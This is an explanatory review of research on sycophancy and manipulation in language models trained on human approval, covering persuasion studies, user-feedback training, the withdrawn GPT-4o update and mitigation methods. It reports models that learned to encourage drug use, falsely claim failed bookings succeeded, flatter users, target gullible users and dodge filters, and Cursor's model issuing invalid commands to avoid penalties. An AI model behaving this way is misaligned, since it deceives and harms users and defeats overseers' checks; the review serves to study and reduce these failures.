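The defense is partly reasonable for the reward model, since real raters often can't check answers and a reward model that learns from them will inherit that limitation. But the raters in the experiment had the passage and three minutes, so the simulated rater was worse than the real ones. The defense doesn't work for the policy, because no weakness in human raters explains why it should see only a tenth of the story.

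This matters for the theorists' prediction, since they worried about a model that knows the right answer but gives a different one because raters believe it. For most of the reading questions, Wen's model couldn't have known the right answer. The experiment shows that a model trained against an automatic reward can learn to write arguments that fool people, even with no person in the training loop. But it doesn't show that a model would do this when it could have answered correctly.

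In the shopping experiment, the model did have the facts and misreported them anyway, but the judge was simulated. The programming task comes closest to combining an informed model with real raters, since the model saw the whole problem about two-thirds of the time. But it used only ten raters and a small model that may have been unable to solve many of the problems. No replication with human raters seems to have followed. A good replication would give the model everything it needs, limit only the raters' time, and measure both accuracy and the false positive rate.

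Both sides accept that rewarding human approval gives models some incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues call this clearly true in theory and say it has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training with paid raters, and their doubt is justified for the reading task.

### Models that people ask to persuade

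Researchers have much stronger evidence that language models can change people's minds when the models are instructed to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and human persuaders argued for policy positions in text conversations with members of the British public. The AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers did no better. When the task was to raise money for Save the Children, the AI's effect on donations was more than three times that of the canvassers.

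Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Across types of persuader, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

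Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05). This fits what Hosking's team found in raters. A rater who reacts like the people in this study would reward a dense, confident answer whether or not its facts were right. The effects faded, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that would not protect a training run, because raters judge answers immediately.

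Model-written arguments can affect people's judgments about answers as well as their opinions about policy. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reading a model's rationale for or against an answer to a common-sense question changed how plausible people thought the answer was. The researchers chose GPT-4o to write the rationales because people in a preliminary test found its rationales the most convincing.

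These results show that models can argue persuasively when researchers instruct them to. That ability doesn't necessarily lead a model to mislead its users. To blame approval training, researchers would need to show that it makes a model more misleading when the user has simply asked for the right answer.

Models can also become persuasive without approval training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. They fine-tuned a range of open models on the same 100,000 example conversations, with no reward for approval. Persuasiveness still rose by about 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. If a larger model wins over more raters, its size might therefore be the reason.

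The same study also tested rewarding persuasion directly. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion, then drew at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N selection with belief change in place of approval. It made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and increased the number of factual claims they made. Overall, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Approval differs from persuasion because a rater can approve of an answer for being clear or correct without changing any opinion. But when raters can't check an answer, approving it may be nearly the same as believing it.

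The evidence closest to ordinary commercial training is a comparison of two GPT-4o releases, from August 2024 and March 2025, that were about the same size but differed in their training after pretraining. Given the same instructions to persuade, the later release moved opinions by 3.5 points more, a larger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI's changes to the training could have made the model more persuasive by rewarding answers that people liked, or by teaching it to pack more information into each reply, but the company hasn't published enough about that training for outsiders to tell.

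## Training on feedback from users themselves

Developers can also train on judgments from their users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Clicks cost the developer almost nothing, unlike comparisons by paid raters. Users also know what they wanted from an answer, which raters have to guess.

Users have a stake in the answer that raters usually lack. A woman who asks a chat model whether she was right to stop speaking to her brother would like the answer to be yes, and she may be upset, which would make her easier to influence. She also follows no rating guidelines and usually sees only one answer. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts is correct, her feedback will favor agreement more than a rater's would.

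Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out another difference. A model generally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so training can only favor tricks that work on raters on average. It can learn about a user from the conversation so far, and sometimes from notes on earlier conversations, so training can favor different tricks for different people.

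### Hearts from Meta's users

Meta has tried training on feedback from users of its chatbot, who can add a heart to a reply, though only about 0.1% of replies get one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would receive hearts. They then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3 for all three, but varied the weight on hearts. Each copy then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

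| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes appeared because users often add a heart to a reply as they end a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. One trained model responded to a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. More often, the tone became cheerier. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship conversations.

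Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, so their experiment can't show whether the models agreed with more false claims. But there was little to prevent it, since the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. The separate rewards for helpfulness and safety had to make up for both weaknesses.

Training on users' behavior can also go wrong without flattery. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trained its model Composer on live interactions with programmers. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures. It could do this because a program can recognize an invalid command, but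 no comparable check exists for unearned praise.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Testing the worst outcomes on real people would be unethical, so Williams and colleagues used language models to play the users. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that behaved well in nearly all of their tests because of its safety training. The model talked with the simulated users, who rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations using KTO, a method that needs only single answers labeled good or bad, rather than pairs of answers to compare. They repeated the process with each updated model.

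They set up four kinds of conversation in which a harmful answer could earn a better rating than a good one.

| Conversation | What the users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Help with a booking | Good news about the booking (they couldn't see error messages) | Claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or talk users out of booking |
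| Advice on trying something risky | The conversation as a whole, if they took the risk and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Strong agreement | Agree with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. For example, the model advised a chef who had survived a heroin overdose to take a small dose before a food critic's visit.

The researchers designed these users to reward certain answers, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to give them. How quickly it learned is more informative, because the method finds new behavior only through random variation in the model's own answers, and almost all of the starting model's answers were harmless. Small differences between harmless answers were apparently enough to lead training toward harmful ones.

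### Why a few susceptible users are enough

In another version of the therapy-style conversations, most users gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and to behave properly with the rest.

Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouraging a harmful plan earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, encouragement earns 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 on average, and training discourages it. But if something in the prompt identifies the susceptible users, encouragement earns +1 in exactly those conversations. The training objective described earlier has a separate solution for each prompt, so negative ratings from other users don't offset the positive ones. The susceptible users' share of the population affects only how many examples of them the training data contains.

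In this experiment, the identifying information was a note in the model's memory about the user's character. The researchers illustrated the result with two versions of a restaurant worker named Mateo, who had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. When the note described Mateo as independent, the model praised him for facing his anger and offered to help with its causes. When the note described him as gullible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

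Real notes would rarely be so explicit. In follow-up experiments where half the users were susceptible, the model learned similar behavior from subtler clues, such as small differences in a user's opening message. In some versions, it distinguished the two groups slightly less well.

The usual tests would have missed much of this. On the sycophancy benchmarks that Sharma's team at Anthropic published in 2023, the harmful models often scored no worse than the original model, and the one trained with 2% susceptible users was indistinguishable from the original. The benchmarks don't include the cues that trigger the harmful behavior, so a good average score is weak evidence of how a model treats a small group of users.

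### Remedies that worked in part

Williams and colleagues tried mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, they reduced the harmful behavior only slightly. The examples did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer relying on those scores would have believed the remedy had worked.

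The researchers also had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and veto the harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that gave GPT-4o mini a written constitution and another that used vetoed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

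In the booking tasks, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about success, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. For example, after an error prevented it from looking up a film festival, it told the user that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first. This resembles Cotra's fear that correcting visible misbehavior would favor kinds that are harder to catch. But some discouragement also appeared without the filter, so the filter may only have shifted training toward a tactic that was already available.

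The researchers also had models reason privately before answering. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most of it rationalized the behavior that training had rewarded.

All of this depends on how realistic the simulated users were. The researchers chose what users would reward, and nobody knows how many real people would give a thumbs-up to advice to take heroin. A large developer would also combine user feedback with other rewards and have staff review the results. The 2% finding partly answers this objection, because the argument requires only a small minority who reward bad advice and some way for the model to recognize them.

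### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement issued soon afterwards, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

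OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, but a hypothetical example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction one point above an agreeing answer, while the signal from users' clicks scores the agreeing answer two points above the correction. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the overall reward favors correction by 0.4 points. If its share drops to 60%, the reward favors agreement by 0.2 points. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, training that had been reducing agreement would then increase it. Several small changes can together cause this reversal even if none would alone.

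OpenAI's usual checks didn't prevent the release. The model generally did well on automated tests of its behavior, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a less forgiving account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Employees told them that trial users were also more likely to come back daily to the updated model. The team in charge of the model's tone found it too eager to validate people and set up an internal channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, which is hard to reconcile with the investigation unless OpenAI was referring only to formal test reports.

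The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured the same thing as the new reward. If training exploits people's liking for flattery, asking them whether they like the result will not reveal a problem. Yet many users complained of flattery within days of the release. Perhaps people enjoy flattery at first but tire of it with repetition, or perhaps those who complained publicly differed from those in the trial. The higher rate of return is some evidence against people tiring of it quickly.

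The episode is suggestive but not conclusive evidence about the mechanism. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the new reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's internal review identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users liked. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the March version the company restored was also sycophantic. The reward introduced in April therefore can't explain all of the model's sycophancy, although OpenAI had already been using thumbs-up data in some form.

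### How much more often models approve

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with people using three sets of prompts: requests for personal advice, accounts of conflicts in which a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and statements describing harmful acts. They report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

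That figure is in percentage points. On requests for advice, humans approved 39% of the time and models about 87% on average, a gap of 48 points. Models therefore approved more than twice as often as people did, not one and a half times as often. The 49 appears to be the average of this gap and the models' approval rates of 51% and 47% on the other two sets of prompts. The human rate for the Reddit conflicts was zero because the researchers selected only posts whose writers the community had blamed. They reported no human answers to the statements about harmful acts.

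The advice figures also leave out every answer that took no explicit side, which was most of them. A table in the preprint, published under the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), shows that when those answers are included, models openly approved in about 25% of answers and people in 12%. The largest difference was in open disapproval, which models expressed in only 3% of answers and people in 19%. These shares are rougher because the AI judge was less reliable at recognizing implicit approval.

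Most of the human answers were popular Reddit comments, and the rest came from advice columnists. Reddit comments become popular when bystanders vote for them, and these voters often favored answers that criticized the person asking. This fits the idea that outsiders reward criticism more readily than the person receiving it does, though Reddit may also favor bluntness more than most places.

The preprint tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the April update. Of that version's answers that took a side, 91% approved of the user. Withdrawing the update could therefore remove only the sycophancy that the update had added.

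### What flattery does to the people who rate it

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how such answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as one over not inviting a sibling to a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the person's conduct as either reasonable or unreasonable.

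People who heard that they had acted reasonably became more convinced of it, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model 8 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single answer, and the effects on their judgment were larger. They also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and about 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

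People trusted an answer less when they knew it came from an AI, but knowing this did not significantly reduce the answer's effect on their judgment. People also didn't seem to notice the flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that 7% of participants who talked to the approving model spontaneously called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical model. A developer who asked these users for feedback would have heard that the approving model was better, but little about bias.

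The experiments probably overstate how much people prefer flattery to good advice. The researchers instructed the comparison model to regard the person's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsh for someone describing an ambiguous quarrel. Most good advisers would say something between flattery and condemnation. The experiments had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The 9% difference in ratings is also modest, although training could amplify it.

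Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for conversations with its Claude models that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over personal decisions. In data from users who had left feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". If a user rated the draft before sending it, the rating couldn't reflect that regret.

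These conversations were rare, with the most common severe kind making up fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. About one in 300 conversations in the sample showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, well below the 2% of susceptible users in the simulation, though a vulnerable person won't necessarily reward bad advice. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. It too sometimes scored the riskier answer higher, so replacing users' clicks with a more carefully designed reward doesn't automatically solve the problem.

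### Memory and agreement

Many chat products now store notes about each user, which gives a model the kind of information that allowed targeting in the simulation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such notes make existing models more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without each student's history or a short profile drawn from it.

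Profiles increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's agreement rose 25% with the full history but did not change significantly with a profile. OpenAI said that memory in its own product worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Artificial conversations containing no information about the user also raised agreement, by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

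Content did matter for politics. The researchers asked two of the models to explain political topics, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. The match improved only when the model could correctly infer a student's politics from the history. Claude Sonnet 4 did so at least roughly for 45% of students, and GPT-4.1 Mini for 71%. A better match might be harmless personalization or a slanted explanation, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings.

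Jain and colleagues didn't train any models, so they can't say whether user feedback caused these effects. Neither the histories nor the profiles significantly changed how often GPT-5.1 agreed, so the effects are not inevitable.

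## Training methods that reduce sycophancy

Developers can reduce sycophancy by changing the examples a model learns from, the reward, the comparisons between answers, or the finished model's internal activations. Most published methods lower the sycophancy score they target. But a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on a test of capitulation, even though it would also refuse to correct its mistakes when users pointed them out. A good method therefore has to preserve agreement when it is warranted. It should also work on kinds of sycophancy that the training data didn't cover, including those where nobody can say what the right answer is.

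### Examples where the user's opinion is no guide

Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google found in 2023 that instruction-tuned models would agree with false sums, and they also published one of the first remedies. They turned labeled examples from public datasets into claims, such as that a certain film review is positive. Each prompt included an invented user's randomly chosen opinion, and the training answer followed the dataset's label regardless of that opinion. The researchers left out claims that the model couldn't judge correctly on its own, because the model couldn't learn from them to put its knowledge ahead of the user's opinion.

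The random opinions are essential. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a dataset without them, in which users give correct answers to problems about greatest common divisors and the model confirms them. A model trained on this data learns to confirm wrong answers too. Every example is true, but working out the answer and repeating what the user said produce the same output, so training does not favor the honest method.

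Training data with too many mistaken users would teach a model to disagree by default. If users are wrong in nine examples out of ten, a model that always disagrees is right 90% of the time without checking the facts. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) avoids this by building two comparisons from each trivia question. In one, the user believes a wrong answer and the chosen reply corrects it. In the other, the user believes the right answer and the chosen reply agrees. A model that always agrees or always disagrees is then wrong half the time.

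The Google team trained on claims about text, but the training also reduced agreement with false sums, so its effect extended to another kind of fact. However, every training answer came from a dataset label. No dataset can provide a correct label for whether a woman was right to stop speaking to her brother, so the method has no obvious way to produce examples for much of social sycophancy.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

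*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), announces a workshop paper by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, whose method changes the reward instead of the examples. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect sycophancy, and subtracted its output from the reward. Shapira and colleagues, who offer a theory of how RLHF amplifies sycophancy, report that the penalty reduced sycophantic behavior under best-of-N selection.

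Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that would be enough. They require that training not make agreement with a false belief more common than it was in the starting model. Of all the policies that meet this requirement, they pick the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. Developers could get that policy by running ordinary training with a corrected reward:

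corrected reward = r − λ · A

λ = max(0, (1/s) · log(m₁/m₀))

As before, A is 1 for agreeing answers and 0 for correcting ones, *s* is the strength of optimization, and m₁ and m₀ are the average exponential weights of agreeing and correcting answers, respectively. Subtracting λ from the score of every agreeing answer divides m₁ by e^(s·λ), which lowers it to m₀. The two groups then have the same average weight, so training no longer shifts the model toward agreement. If correcting answers already have more weight, λ is 0 and the reward is unchanged.

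In the earlier example, a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction. Then m₁ = e^s and m₀ = 1, so λ = (1/s) · s = 1. The penalty cancels the extra point, so agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 54% at strength 1 or 98% at strength 5.

A penalty that only cancels the average gap isn't enough when scores vary. Suppose half of the agreeing answers score 0 and half score 2, while all the corrections score 0. The average gap is still one point, but exponential weighting favors the answers that score 2. At strength 1, m₁ = (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19, so the required penalty is λ ≈ 1.43. A penalty of 1 would let agreement rise to about 40%. The required penalty grows with optimization pressure, from 1.05 at strength 0.1 to 1.66 at strength 2. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer to a given prompt, so well-written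 ones keep their advantage over badly written ones, and training can still improve the writing.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation and might not generalize to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. This penalty controls only the average rate of agreement. In the earlier mix of prompts, the reward favors agreement on 40% and correction on the other 60%. At strength 1, a penalty of about 0.72 keeps average agreement at its starting level of 15%, but agreement still rises from 30% to 36% on the prompts where the reward favors it, while falling from 5% to about 1% on the rest.

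The guarantee is also relative to the starting model, so a model that endorses 60% of false beliefs after SFT could keep endorsing 60% of them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was already present after SFT, and concludes that prevention should start with the data for pretraining and instruction tuning. This penalty doesn't change that data.

Developers have to know which beliefs are false to apply the penalty. If they penalized agreement on every prompt, they would also penalize agreement with users who are right. With a penalty of 1, strength 1 and an otherwise neutral reward, a model's rate of agreement with correct users would drop from 90% to 77%.

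They also have to recognize agreement, which a model can express through framing or omission without saying that the user is right. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will be noisy, and that optimizing against it risks exploiting its errors. A model might stop agreeing openly and instead agree through what it leaves out. Cotra had a similar fear, that penalties would only make misbehavior harder to see. Shapira and colleagues also did not test the minimal penalty in training, so any advantage over Papadatos and Freedman's cruder version is still theoretical.

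### Correcting the reward model

Another option is to fix the reward model so that agreeing with the user doesn't raise an answer's score. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models often reverse their ranking of a right and a wrong answer when the user suggests the wrong one. Developers could score the same answer with and without the user's suggestion, and train the reward model to shrink the difference.

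A user's bare suggestion usually shouldn't change an answer's score much, so training could penalize large changes without anyone having to know which answer is right. This would remove some deserved deference, though, for example to a nurse's guess about a patient the model knows nothing about. It would also be hard to apply to personal advice, where the user's account of events is usually the only one available.

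As a simpler correction, Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before each conversation, which led Claude 2's reward model to select less sycophantic answers. This can work only where the reward model has already learned to distinguish true answers from false ones, which is least likely for misconceptions that raters share.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) keeps the flawed reward and gives the model a label describing the flaw. In one experiment, Qwen2.5 7B checks a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem and earns extra reward for agreeing. The extra reward varies from prompt to prompt, and the label indicates how suggestible the evaluator is. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, a value that never appeared in training, to test whether the model will behave as it would for an evaluator who isn't swayed by agreement.

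To use this method with people, developers would have to measure each rater's suggestibility on questions with known answers, but they could then apply those suggestibility labels to questions without known answers. The danger is that the model learns to be sycophantic when something signals that a user is suggestible. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a model needed only small clues to treat susceptible users differently from others.

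### Why filtering the data failed

If particular examples made a model sycophantic, developers could find and delete them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* tested this on Olmo 3, which had begun to capitulate much more often during its preference stage. Blank and colleagues first measured how that stage had changed the model's internal activations on their test questions. For each training pair, they then measured how the activations for the chosen answer differed from those for the rejected one. They most suspected the pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction as the overall change.

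Other researchers had used this method to reduce a different unwanted behavior by 63% by deleting 30,000 pairs. Blank and colleagues deleted up to 60,000, but capitulation hardly changed.

They also selected the 25,000 pairs they expected to make a model most sycophantic. They scored each pair by how much more a sycophantic instruction raised another model's probability of the chosen answer than of the rejected one. Training on these pairs produced slightly more capitulation than training on 25,000 random pairs under some settings, but no more under the settings Olmo 3's developers used. The same selection method worked on an older preference dataset, so the method was not obviously the problem.

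Filtering failed because the cause was spread across many examples rather than concentrated in a few. Each pair of answers from the large and tiny Qwen models, whatever its subject, reflected a little of the general difference between the two models. Blank and colleagues found that about 75,000 random Qwen pairs were enough to produce the full rise in capitulation, and the dataset had 125,000. Even if all 60,000 deleted pairs had been Qwen pairs, 65,000 would have remained, along with another 125,000 pairs that a GPT model had judged, which also raised capitulation somewhat.

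The model learned to give in to users even though a check of its training labels would have found little wrong. The chosen answers rarely endorsed a false premise that the rejected answers corrected. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a true premise, that answer was chosen 87.3% of the time.

Developers therefore have to change which models write the answers. Blank and colleagues recommend taking chosen and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy. In practice, a judge picks from a large pool. If both models give in 20% of the time, the log-ratio of their rates is log(0.2/0.2) = 0, and the contrast between them should no longer push the student toward giving in. Developers need known answers only to test the models that write the pairs, so they can apply the method to prompts on any subject.

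Matching two models on sycophancy could narrow the gap in ability that made the pairs useful, because larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic. Reversing the labels cut capitulation to 0.6%, but only by training the student to prefer the tiny model's answers. Models matched on how often they capitulate could also still differ in how much they flatter people.

### Editing and steering the model's internals

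*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) describes several methods that target the parts of a model linked to sycophancy. Pinpoint tuning retrains only the responsible attention heads, components that pass information between the words of a text. In steering, researchers find a direction in the model's activations that separates sycophantic answers from others, then push the activations away from it while the model writes, without changing the model's weights.

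Anthropic researchers developed a version of this in 2025 with "persona vectors", directions for traits such as sycophancy that they found by contrasting answers written under opposite instructions. Pushing a finished model away from the sycophancy direction reduced the trait but could also make the model less capable. Pushing it *toward* that direction during training, then removing the push afterwards, did less damage to its capabilities. Because the push already supplied the trait, training did less to build it into the model's weights.

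Researchers need examples of sycophancy to find the sycophancy direction, but they can steer along it without knowing whether a particular user is right. This makes steering easy to use on questions without known answers. But because it applies the same change in every conversation, it is also likely to suppress agreement that the user deserves. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites an analysis in which steering had this effect, and reports a similar effect on models' willingness to correct their own mistakes.

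Steering may not carry over well between behaviors either. Blank and colleagues cite evidence that agreement and flattery have independent directions in a model's activations. Steering that makes a model less likely to accept a false date could therefore leave its praise for a bad poem unchanged.

### When models become too stubborn

Ma and colleagues tested how often anti-sycophancy training makes models ignore good evidence. They asked four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters a set of questions. If a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. If it answered wrongly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer. For example, a model that attributed a violin concerto by Max Bruch to Tchaikovsky received a note naming Bruch as the composer.

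Before the extra training, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers under pressure, averaged over four datasets, and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given the note. Qwen3 8B abandoned 17.1% and corrected 53.7%. Every model used the same note less when the user presented it as their own claim, so the models already gave somewhat less weight to correct information when it came from a user.

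The researchers then used DPO to train each model, separately on each dataset, to keep its right answers under pressure. Capitulation fell in 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations. In nine of those 12, the model also became worse at using evidence presented in at least one of the two ways, though sometimes only slightly.

The table shows three results for Llama 3.1 8B as changes in percentage points. The evidence column refers to the version with a plain reference note.

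| Training and dataset | Gives up right answers | Corrects wrong answers with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure, fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Resisting pressure, obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Both skills together, fact-checking | −26.4 | +0.9 |

Given 100 right answers under pressure and 100 wrong answers followed by a note, all from the fact-checking dataset, the model trained only to resist pressure would keep about 33 more of the right answers than before but correct about 54 fewer of the wrong ones. It would end up with about 21 fewer right answers overall, although its sycophancy score had improved considerably.

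The result on obscure facts shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable, and the last row shows that training on both skills can avoid most of the damage. But joint training failed to improve both skills in seven of the 16 combinations. Training meant to make a model resist pressure can also harm one that already resists it well. Qwen3 was such a model, and after the training it became more likely to give in on all four datasets.

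Ma and colleagues found that some of the same attention heads and neurons are involved when a model drops an answer because a user objects and when it drops one because the evidence is against it. The steering directions for the two behaviors also partly align. Separating these directions before steering made the effect a little more selective on one dataset, but only in some models.

The size of the trade-off also depends on how much the model can write. Blank and colleagues, for example, told models to reply with only a concise answer. *Room to Reconsider* reports that when a model has room to reason, even an empty "Are you sure?" can prompt it to find and fix a mistake. Training a model to ignore such questions would lose this benefit. One could intervene only when the model's first answer was right, but the paper notes that this works only as well as the model can tell when it is right.

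Instructing a model not to be sycophantic requires no training but can have similar drawbacks. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that such an instruction reduced errors that matched the user's false belief by up to 6.5 percentage points. In some cases it also changed models' correct answers to uncertain ones.

In a study published by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, asking a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The study also found that models were much more sycophantic toward statements than toward questions, and that sycophancy increased when the user sounded more certain. Turning statements into questions doesn't require knowing whether they are true or telling the model to distrust anyone.

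Training against sycophancy could also make a model cold. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares ordinary models with copies trained to be warmer, using questions posed with and without a mistaken belief from the user. This isolates errors caused by the user's belief, because questions that a model gets wrong both times cancel out. The link between warmth and sycophancy suggests that training against sycophancy might reduce warmth, but the experiment didn't test this. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy, capitulation and the use of evidence, none of which would reveal a change in tone. Developers can at least write chosen answers that correct people kindly.

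### Whether a fix carries over

A method that reduces one kind of sycophancy may have little effect on another. Yao and colleagues found that deference and capitulation have different origins, so removing the capitulation added by later training would leave the earlier deference in place.

Small changes in the wording of an objection can affect whether a model keeps its answer. In Yao and colleagues' tests, when the user named an alternative answer, most of the later models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Blank and colleagues found that every model they tested gave in more often when the objection named a specific wrong answer. A model trained to keep its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may therefore still give in when asked "Isn't it B?"

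Factual questions with known answers are easy to produce in large numbers, so training can make a model less likely to give in to users on facts while it still approves of whatever they do when they ask for personal advice. The safety examples that Williams and colleagues tried similarly improved benchmark scores much more than the model's treatment of susceptible users.

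## Whether newer models are less sycophantic

Most newer models keep a correct answer when a user objects once, which the chat models of 2023 often failed to do. They do much worse when the user keeps arguing, and they are more prone than earlier models to praise whatever the user already likes. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a poor baseline for judging progress because nearly any model seems less sycophantic by comparison. Tests that compare several generations of models on the same conversations are more informative.

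### What developers report

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with changes meant to reduce sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists OpenAI's scores as 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons before answering. Lower scores are better, and the standard model's was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In OpenAI's preliminary comparisons on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*.

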